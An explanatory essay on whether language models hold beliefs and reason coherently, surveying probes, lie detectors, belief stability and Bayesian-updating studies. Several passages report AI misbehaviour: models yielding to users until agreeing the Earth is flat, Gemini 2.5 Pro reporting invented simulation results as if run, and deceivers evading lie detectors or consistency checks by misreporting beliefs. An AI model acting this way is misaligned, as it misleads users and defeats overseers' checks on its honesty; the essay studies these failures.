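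The model with the longer context made better predictions. Its beliefs also correlate with something real, since planets do move in ellipses. If a passing star disturbed the orbit, the old ellipse would no longer describe the planet's path, but the law of gravitation would still apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would handle unfamiliar situations like this better.

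## How to find out what a machine believes

We have to find out what a machine's beliefs are before we can compare them with reality. Liu and colleagues could read the gravitational force from an orbit model's internal activity, but finding a quantity inside a network doesn't show that the network believes anything about it. Whether it does depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have two main accounts.

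### Two accounts of belief

On the first account, interpretationism, a system's beliefs are whatever best explains its behaviour, assuming it is rational. Its best-known defenders are the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's view that any system is a believer, in the fullest sense, if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. As Jago explains in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, Dennett's method is to ask what a rational agent in the system's position ought to believe and want, then predict that the system will act accordingly.

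Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this to language models in 2025. On their definition, a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Physics could in principle predict everything a person does without mentioning beliefs, so the definition needs a standard for "well enough". *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) requires, roughly, that the hypothesis be simpler than the alternatives by a sufficient margin and predict accurately in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise.

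On the second account, a system believes something if it has the right kind of internal representation of it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein survey several theories of what makes an internal state represent a fact, such as carrying information about it, being caused by it, or sharing its structure. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask more specifically whether a language model internally marks sentences as true or false, perhaps with some degree of confidence, and uses those marks when generating text.

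The two accounts disagree about Blockhead, an imaginary AI that looks up every action in a huge table. We can easily predict its behaviour by treating it as rational, so an interpretationist has reason to say it has beliefs. On the representational account, it has no beliefs, because the table lists only actions and nothing in it represents how things are.

### Whether rationality can still be tested

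Interpretationism makes it hard to tell how rational a machine is. Suppose a machine says that an event has a 20% chance, but accepts a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is favourable only if the machine's credence is above one third. We could conclude that the machine is irrational, that it likes taking risks, or that its real credence is 40%, not the 20% it stated. An interpreter who always chooses a reading on which the machine is rational will never find a machine irrational.

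Jago objects that Dennett's method also ascribes too many beliefs. It predicts that any student who wants to do well will get full marks in a first-year logic exam, and that someone who knows the axioms of a theory believes all its theorems. Dennett's answer was to assume perfect rationality and revise downwards. Jago examines two ways of doing this systematically and finds that both fail, because people's limits are uneven. A logician may prove a complex theorem and then have trouble with a corollary that looks simpler. Jago proposes that we never ascribe a belief that the believer couldn't assent to, given its cognitive limits.

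This circularity does less harm if a researcher assumes one part of rationality and tests another. She might assume that the more likely a machine thinks a possibility is, the more willing it is to act on it. She can still test whether its credences are accurate, add up to 1, and change correctly when it learns something. The assumption also leaves open whether the machine has beliefs at all, because its actions may not fit this pattern.

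### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on an assumption of this kind. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the record of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average.

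They asked 16 questions about each case, each in a separate conversation. One asked for a probability as a number, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for the range in which the probability fell. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these included no further guidance, and the other 12 came in sets of three that should have the same answer. For example, in one prompt they told the model to screen if the chance of disease was at least 10%. In another, they offered a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. In a third, they said that missing a case was nine times as bad as a needless screening. Someone who only wants the best average result should say yes to all three if she thinks the chance of disease is above 10%.

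Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind a model's 16 answers to a case. This is its latent belief, a degree of belief inferred from many answers instead of read off one. For each yes-or-no decision they used the formula

ln(Pr(yes) / Pr(no)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)), with β above 0

Here α measures how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and β how sharply its choice depends on its belief. Only z varies from case to case. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when ln(z / (1 − z)) = −α/β. If that happens at z = 0.1 and β is 2, the model will say yes about 84% of the time when z is 0.2, and about 18% when z is 0.05. For the question that asks for a number, they assumed that the answers scatter around z. These restrictions matter because a single number could encode any pattern of answers if the formulas were complicated enough.

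After fitting the formulas to one set of cases, the researchers tested them on new ones. They estimated z, the hidden number for each case, from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often these ranked two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible formulas, brought no detectable improvement.

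A harder test was to predict answers for a kind of prompt or an area left out of the fitting. The predictions stayed accurate for the best models, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation even when both the kind of prompt and the area were new, but accuracy fell considerably for weaker models.

Just asking a model for its probability would take much less effort, and for the strongest models this works well. That one answer achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive success of all the other answers combined. If the other answers together scored 0.90, for example, the stated probability alone might score 0.87. It was a noticeably poorer guide for weak models.

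The best evidence that z is a belief about disease comes from the prompts with different thresholds. Without them, z might only reflect age, since a model could give older patients higher probabilities and also recommend screening them. The strongest of the three models Smolin and Wilder compared, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, changed its decisions at close to the credence each prompt specified. To do that, it had to turn age and everything else in the profile into something that works like a probability. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B followed the thresholds less closely, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B less closely still.

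The weaker models also reacted to wording, often needing a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder point out that a dislike of risk could justify this, and they don't conclude that these models lack beliefs. The models' decisions still varied with a common number, although the models didn't seem to treat that number as a probability and apply the stated rule to it. So the method can find a believer that reasons badly, which an interpreter who always chose the rational reading could not do.

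### The model or the instance

A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once and may say different things in them. Smolin and Wilder tested whether the beliefs they had inferred belonged to the model as a whole or to the instance in a single conversation. For 30 cases in each area, they had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times without stating a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability each time.

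A model's answers to a single case were more alike when they followed the same piece of reasoning. In a typical area, differences in reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in those answers. An observer could still predict one instance's answers fairly well from another's, so instances of a model have much in common. But her predictions were usually better, sometimes much better, when she based them on the instance's own answers.

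Background knowledge seems to belong to the model, then, and opinions about a particular patient at least partly to the instance. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a system has beliefs only if it can change them in response to strong evidence against them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, if her premises are correct, language models have no beliefs, although her argument might allow them beliefs that are active only at the moment. An instance is more likely to meet her condition than the model is, because it can change its estimate during a conversation.

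The character a model is playing could also be the believer. A model asked to speak as a conspiracy theorist will say that the Moon landings were staged, and it isn't obvious whether to attribute that claim to the model, to the instance or only to the character.

### Saying one thing and doing another

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) take the probability a model states, its elicited belief, and test whether its decisions could have come from that belief. They don't need to know the model's goal, because they assume only that it roughly pursues one, and that how well it does so depends on its action and on whether the patient is ill.

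Two conditions follow. First, the stated probability must contain everything the model's decision reveals about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease but diagnoses it in only 40 of them, and those 40 turn out to be ill more often than the other 60. The model's decisions then reflected information about the patients that its stated probability left out. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill.

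Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. Two used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used an expert's probability models of fever and crying in children. The models could make the diagnosis, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though mostly by a small amount. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama. The models did better on the second condition, which nine combinations clearly met. Six were compatible with a weaker version, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

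Some of the information may be missing from the stated probabilities because the researchers asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, to keep one answer from influencing the other. If instances form somewhat different opinions of the same patient, as Smolin and Wilder found, one instance's decision can contain information that another's estimate lacks, even if each states its own belief accurately.

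A model that passes both tests behaves like a roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief, but it could have learned to imitate such an agent. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass by misreporting its belief and then acting to match. They also found that models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities didn't necessarily have coherent probabilities, so an evaluator who assumes the first kind of rationality can't also assume the second.

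### Searching for truth inside the network

Examining a language model's internal workings might make deception easier to detect. As the model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read information from them. Herrmann and Levinstein think this access makes up for the difficulty of applying the usual methods to a language model. An economist can use a proper scoring rule to pay people for stating their real credences, but a language model can't collect the money and may not be motivated by it. However, researchers can inspect and alter every number in the model, which they can't do with a person's brain.

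Researchers can train a belief probe on sentences that people have labelled true or false, but where the labels are wrong, or nobody knows the answer, the probe may learn what people think instead of what the model thinks. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then took the numbers inside the network for each version and subtracted the average for all versions with the same answer, so that the probe couldn't simply detect which word was there. Finally, they searched the remaining numbers for a direction that classed one answer to each question as true and the other as false.

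The probe turns the two versions into probabilities, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". Exactly one of them is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, and the search penalizes any departure from this by

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

A probe that always answered 0.5 would escape this penalty and be useless, so there is another penalty for hedging, which is the square of the smaller probability. The search looks for the direction with the lowest total:

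| p⁺ | p⁻ | Penalty for inconsistency | Penalty for hedging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Over ten sets of questions, the probe answered 71.2% correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The most striking result came from the model UnifiedQA. When Burns and colleagues put questions with wrong answers before the real one, the accuracy of the model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to keep representing the right answers while it wrote wrong ones. But swapping "true" and "false" leaves the penalties unchanged, so the search can't establish which end of the direction it finds means "true". For the evaluation, the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher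 accuracy.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that this probe and one that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published in 2023 failed in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell had trained theirs on labelled statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". On common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". This happened even when the probe was retrained with some sentences containing "not". The probe had learned something that correlated with truth in its original sentences but wasn't truth.

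The search without labels has a related weakness, because many properties besides truth satisfy its rules. For clear-cut questions, "most Westerners believe this" is usually true of one answer and false of the other, so a probe that detects popular opinion could score just as well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly points out that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

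### Four requirements and later results

In response to these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements. An internal representation counts as more belief-like the better it meets them:

1. Accuracy: it is mostly right about plain facts that the model should know.
2. Coherence: it respects "not" and "and", and stays the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning.
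3. Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
4. Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

The first two requirements, accuracy and coherence, bring back some of the circularity. Davidson argued that we can't interpret someone as having beliefs unless most of them are true and fit together, and Herrmann and Levinstein adapt his idea. If a probe's readings contradict one another, the fault may lie in the probe or in the model's beliefs, and a researcher can't tell which from accuracy and coherence alone. Herrmann and Levinstein require only rough coherence, so she can still find some mistakes. But she can't find that a model's beliefs are mostly incoherent, because by their standard its states wouldn't count as beliefs.

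Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave models questions with a false hint, such as a claim that the capital of France is New York. They measured how dominant each candidate answer was by the share of layers and reasoning steps at which they could decode it from the network. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, the true answer typically led the false one by 0.45 without a hint. The false answer led by 0.22 when the hint attributed the claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and by 0.40 when it attributed the claim to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Mentioning only that New York is a city left the true answer 0.34 ahead, so the word alone didn't cause the reversal. Strengthening one of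 the candidates inside a network steered the final answer towards it 66.7% to 85.4% of the time.

That is good evidence that the model uses the representation. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model takes it to be true. A person told to answer as if New York were the capital also keeps New York in mind and lets it guide her answer, but we wouldn't say she believes New York is the capital.

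Truth probes can also fail when a model is role-playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested whether eight existing probes would flag the falsehoods or track the character's beliefs instead. Many of the probes failed, especially at telling right answers from wrong ones given by the same character. A probe that only distinguishes a conspiracy theorist from an honest assistant may look like a lie detector if it isn't also tested on true and false statements from the same character.

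The hardest thing to obtain is a model whose real belief is known to differ from what it says. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, using 13 models specially trained to have hidden beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. On ordinary lies induced by a prompt, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. It did well partly because the study had chosen beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

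For now, outputs are better evidence than probes of what a strong model believes, if the model has no reason to mislead anyone. Probes are most needed when a model may be misleading people, but they have performed worst in those cases.

### How firmly a belief is held

Two beliefs can have the same credence, yet one can be easier to change. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One question was which Brazilian was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. When the researchers added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

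Xu and colleagues thought a model's belief would be more resistant to pressure if the model also knew related facts. They scored each fact by multiplying the model's accuracy on it by the geometric mean of its accuracy on related facts. If a model always correctly names a vice-president, but answers two questions about his career correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. For each of four models, they took the facts it had always got right and compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points for the top group and by 23 to 29 for the bottom group. The related answers have to be correct, not just consistent with one another, so the score measures how much a model knows about a subject as well as how well its beliefs fit together.

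*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested five beliefs that a model should hold more firmly than most: that 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. The researchers argued against these in long conversations with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. They appealed to friendship and trust, or argued that a system trained on text can't really know anything, but offered no evidence about the beliefs themselves.

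Every model eventually accepted the false claim or suspended judgement. The older models usually did so within three to eight turns. DeepSeek's reasoning model agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable. Several newer models resisted such appeals but eventually yielded to the philosophical arguments. Sokol and colleagues observe that no model did what they would expect a person to do, which is to admit that she can't answer the argument and go on believing that 2 + 2 = 4.

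They didn't test any people, though. They also counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in at least one of five runs, so the results don't show how often models give way. A model may also have agreed with the user without changing its belief, and nobody checked whether its internal representation of the Earth's shape had changed along with its words. Any change was limited to that conversation, since the same model would begin a new one by saying that the Earth is round.

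Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure firmness from the inside. Suppose a model gives equal credence to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. Dies and colleagues define the stability of a belief P as

the number of statements x with Cr(P | x) above a threshold, divided by the number of all statements x

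where x ranges over the other statements in a test set that the model doesn't disbelieve. If there are 1,000 of these, and the belief survives the supposition of 880 of them, its stability is 0.88. To estimate the credences, they used a probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, had developed after finding flawed assumptions in earlier ones. It can classify a statement as true, false or neither, which is useful for sentences about invented cities or drugs. For Cr(P | x), they had it read the network's activity on the sentence "Given x, P".

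Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's credence explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The readings were almost never exactly coherent, but adjusting them, typically by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points depending on the subject, would have made them coherent.

Dies and colleagues tested whether stability affects behaviour by pairing beliefs that had similar credences but different stability, then having a user disagree with the model three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in its first answer changed more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The differences were small, and only 11 of the 36 were clearly above zero. The stability measure also depends on the probe and on which other statements are in the test set, so a score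 of 0.88 means little outside the experiment that produced it.

Stability is desirable only in a belief that deserves to be held firmly. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief could be very stable because it resists all evidence. A Moon-landing sceptic whose credences hardly change whatever he sees would score very well on stability.

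## Testing whether machines reason as the formal standard requires

If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election, anyone can see before the votes are in that it has made a mistake. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using such mistakes to evaluate systems that outperform the people evaluating them. People can't mark such a system's answers, but they can look for answers that break a rule they understand. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, GPT-4 forecasts in which a sports record got worse, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his record.

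### Related answers that have to agree

The simplest tests use the rules of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 32B. They took questions about future events from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, and wrote variants with a fixed logical relation to the originals. Gemini broke all three of the rules they tested:

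| Rule | Formula | Gemini's answers in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Cr(A) + Cr(not-A) = 1 | China blockades Taiwan before September 2026: 35%. It doesn't: 88% |
| Implication | Cr(A) ≤ Cr(B) if A implies B | Russia holds at least 75% of Donbas in late October 2026: 80%. At least 70%: 60% |
| Rewording | Cr(A) = Cr(A′) if A and A′ mean the same | India and Pakistan's conflict kills at least 1,000 people before 2027: 3%. The toll reaches four figures: 10% |

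The researchers tested ten scenarios for each rule. When they asked every question in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and rule produced a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked related questions one after another in the same conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. This fits Goldstein's suggestion that an instance can be coherent even if the underlying model is not.

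The rate for separate conversations probably overstates the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any departure from a rule, however small, and the models picked their words partly at random. A model that gave 50% for an event and 51% for its negation would have failed. The two questions in one pair also differed slightly in meaning, since a court can temporarily block restrictions on postal ballots without striking them down. But small random variation probably doesn't explain 35% and 88%.

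In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured the random variation separately. They tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers a question with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. Exactly one of three possible labels applied to each of their 160 items. For example, one sentence might follow from another, contradict it, or do neither. The sum of Jev's credences in "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Random variation, which they measured by repeating identical questions, would account for only about 0.013.

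Some of Qwen's incoherence came from the method used to read its credences. The average miss was 0.122 with the probabilities the model wrote down, and 0.293 with the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word. With the first-word method, Qwen in effect rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. With written probabilities, it more often accepted both.

The same test can expose a bias without an answer key. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so Jev's average credence that a given label applies should be 1/3. It was 0.38, so Jev overrates such statements on average.

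### How credences should change

A model can be coherent at each moment and still update badly. One rule for updating is that the order of the evidence shouldn't matter, unless the order itself is informative:

Cr(H | E₁, then E₂) = Cr(H | E₂, then E₁)

Conditioning multiplies the odds by one factor for each piece of evidence, and the product is the same in any order. After seeing one head and one tail, the reasoner who thought a coin landed heads either 30% or 80% of the time should have a credence of about 0.57 in 30%, whichever came first. A model that gave 0.65 when the tail came last and 0.5 when it came first would break this rule. Filbry and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models weighted evidence by its position in the prompt.

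Another rule concerns the size of an update. For two rival hypotheses, Bayes' theorem requires

change in ln(Cr(H₁) / Cr(H₂)) = ln(Cr(E | H₁) / Cr(E | H₂))

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured both sides of the theorem using the probabilities that models give to pieces of text. In one example, a person says they prefer social observers before naming a favourite author. The left side is how much this remark raises the model's odds of "Jane Austen" over "William Shakespeare" as the next words. The right side is how much more likely the remark is, according to the same model, from someone who favours Austen than from someone who favours Shakespeare. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides, which they calculated over 6,460 cases. It was 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 and 0.74 for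 the largest Llama and Qwen models they tested.

A correlation doesn't show whether the updates are large enough, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a coefficient of 1. These models typically moved only 30% to 48% as far as their own probabilities required. If a model moved half as far as it should, evidence that favours a hypothesis by 4 to 1 would only double the hypothesis's odds, so a credence of 50% would rise to 67% instead of 80%. All the models were fairly small and had no training beyond text prediction, so the results may not apply to the models people use now.

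*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied the coefficient to long games. In one game, the opponent is one of two types. If the first type plays move A 80% of the time and the second plays it 40% of the time, each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 15. The researchers measured the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B both by prompting the models and by using probes.

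At first, the beliefs read by the probes followed Bayes' theorem better than the stated beliefs did. But the coefficient for the probed beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value by round 10. In a poker game and in a word game with a hidden impostor, it had fallen that far by the third turn. Llama's updates started at about the right size and later became too small. The probes might have become less reliable as the games went on, but the coefficient for stated beliefs fell too.

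### Drift in a known direction

A reasoner also shouldn't expect her credence to drift in a direction she can predict. Before the evidence arrives, her expected posterior must equal her prior:

expected value of Cr_new(H) = Cr_old(H)

A Bayesian reasoner expects her credence after seeing evidence to equal, on average, her credence now. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. In the mammogram problem, the 9.8% of women who test positive have a 9.2% chance of cancer, and the 90.2% who test negative have a 0.11% chance. The weighted average is 1%, the same as the prior. A doctor who expected the test to raise her credence on average would have reason to raise it before seeing the result.

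Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested language models for this property in 2024. They found violations on artificial tasks, such as generating random numbers, and concluded that the models do not in general learn from examples as a Bayesian would. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues ran a similar test with ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. A model's own answers give it no new information about the world, so they shouldn't change its credences on average.

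Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60%. If answering A would raise this to 80%, and giving another answer would lower it to 45%, the expected probability of A for the next answer is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 45% = 66%, a drift of six points. Llama's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues treat the settled probabilities as a coherent belief, though they note that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale.

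The belief a model settled on could be less accurate than a single answer. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time by this method. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues also trained models to drift less, with mixed effects on calibration. They warn that this training stabilizes incorrect beliefs as well as correct ones.

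He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for drift while a model reasons. They had GPT-4o read the reasoning step by step and rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the model seemed to believe the claim in question. Then they fitted the line

change in credence = M × earlier credence + constant

If M is above 0, high credences rise relative to low ones, as they would if the model kept reinforcing its first opinion. With an M of 0.1, a credence of 0.8 gains 0.05 more at each step than a credence of 0.3. For models reasoning on their own, M was above 0 in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions from a Reddit forum. A prompt to think critically made little difference overall.

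A reasoner can have a positive M even if she updates correctly. The martingale rule is about what she expects, and an onlooker may be able to predict a drift that she can't. Suppose her priors are too close to 50%, so that 90% of the events she considers 70% likely happen, but only 10% of those she considers 30% likely do. As good evidence comes in, her credences will on average move away from 50%, even if she conditions perfectly. But this drift should make her forecasts more accurate. In the study, forecasts tended to be less accurate when M was further from 0, and at an M of about 0.04 they were worse than answering 50% every time. Entrenchment is therefore the more likely explanation for the positive M in the forecasts.

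### Compared with an exact reasoner

Filbry and colleagues also used two games to compare models with a program that conditions exactly. In 20 Questions, a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Nobody has objective probabilities for each answer given each animal, so the researchers asked the model for them one at a time and calculated the posterior they implied. The comparison shows whether the model's overall view agrees with its separate judgements.

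ProteinWorld checks a model's probabilities against an external standard. The researchers generate fictional proteins and laboratory tests, and give the model the prior, all the relevant probabilities and the test results so far. The model must then state how likely each protein is.

One small example had four equally likely proteins and a test result of −1.47. That result was about 29 times as likely for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and almost impossible for the other two, so the correct posteriors were 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. When Gemma 4 31B had to answer immediately, it gave 0.643 and 0.357, as if the evidence favoured Xylocorein by less than 2 to 1. It gave the correct figures when it could reason in writing first.

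Written reasoning made a similar difference in the full experiments. Without it, all five models' probabilities soon differed widely from the exact posterior in both games. By the end, the models assigned the right answer a probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that assigned by an exact reasoner that chose its own questions or tests. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were mainly arithmetic mistakes or answers cut short.

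In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the posterior, and the practical method is to simulate many cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but it couldn't run code. It wrote as though it had run the simulation and then reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from rough averages and ruled out two proteins that had a combined chance of 42%. With a tool for running code, it wrote a correct simulation:

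| Protein | Reference posterior | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0 | 0.266 |

The two zeros are especially harmful because conditioning can never raise a credence of 0. The invented simulation might be harder for a user to catch, since the model described a sound method. Gemma 4 31B recognized that it couldn't run code and made a numerical approximation instead of inventing a simulation.

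Filbry and colleagues conclude that models with suitable tools could already handle complex belief updates in science. ProteinWorld only partly supports this, because the model receives the hypotheses, the prior and the probability of every result, as in the mammogram problem. Scientists usually have to work these out themselves.

### Training a model on a Bayesian's choices

In a 2026 study, Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried to train a model to update its beliefs better. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the user gives each feature a fixed weight that the model has to infer. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of the model on the user's true choices. They trained another on the choices of a Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes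 wrong. The assistant is a program that conditions on the earlier rounds and recommends the flight with the highest expected value for the user.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined these copies, mainly versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The copy that had learned from the assistant matched the assistant's recommendation 84% of the time. The copy that had learned from true choices did so 69% of the time, and the original model did little better than the one in three expected by chance.

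This measure favours the first copy, because it compares both copies with the first one's teacher. But a fallible teacher could plausibly be better than the right answers, because the user's choices in the early rounds depend on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed. Training on those choices partly rewards lucky guesses, whereas the assistant's choices depend only on evidence the model has also seen.

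A model could learn to copy the assistant's choices without reasoning as it does. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore set four requirements, each more demanding than the one before:

1. The model acts as a Bayesian would.
2. Its network represents the credences that Bayes' theorem prescribes.
3. Those credences influence what it recommends.
4. It turns them into recommendations as the Bayesian assistant does, by expected value.

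Both copies met the first requirement to a fair degree. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change their accuracy, and both did worse when the user made several choices at random, as expected. The assistant-trained copy's mistakes were also more sensible. When it was wrong, it gave the assistant's last choice a probability of 17% on average, compared with 26% for the other copy.

To test the second requirement, the researchers used probes to read the networks' credences about the user's preferences. Both copies had such credences in their middle layers, and the assistant-trained copy's credences were closer to the assistant's.

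To test the third requirement, they altered the network's activity to insert a particular belief, for instance that the user strongly prefers one end of the price range. They then checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when the assistant's would have. The assistant-trained copy scored 0.77 and the other scored 0.52, which is close to chance. Random alterations of the same size had almost no effect. Inserting the first copy's beliefs into the second raised the second's score only to 0.61, so better beliefs closed only part of the gap.

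To test the fourth requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated exactly which recommendation was best given the credences their probes had found. For the assistant-trained copy, this raised agreement with the assistant only from 84% to 86%. For the other copy, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, which suggests that this copy had learned things about the user that it didn't fully use. They judge that the assistant-trained copy meets the first two requirements and partly meets the other two. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama and Qwen, but only on this one task, with simulated users whose tastes never change.

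### Judging a system that knows more than its judges

For forecasts about the distant future, or from a system that forecasts better than any person, consistency may be all that anyone can check right away. A failed check shows that at least one forecast is wrong by some minimum amount. Gemini gave a 35% chance that Taiwan would be blockaded and an 88% chance that it wouldn't, which add up to 123%. Whatever the right credence was, at least one of the two answers was off by 11.5 points or more, though the check can't show which.

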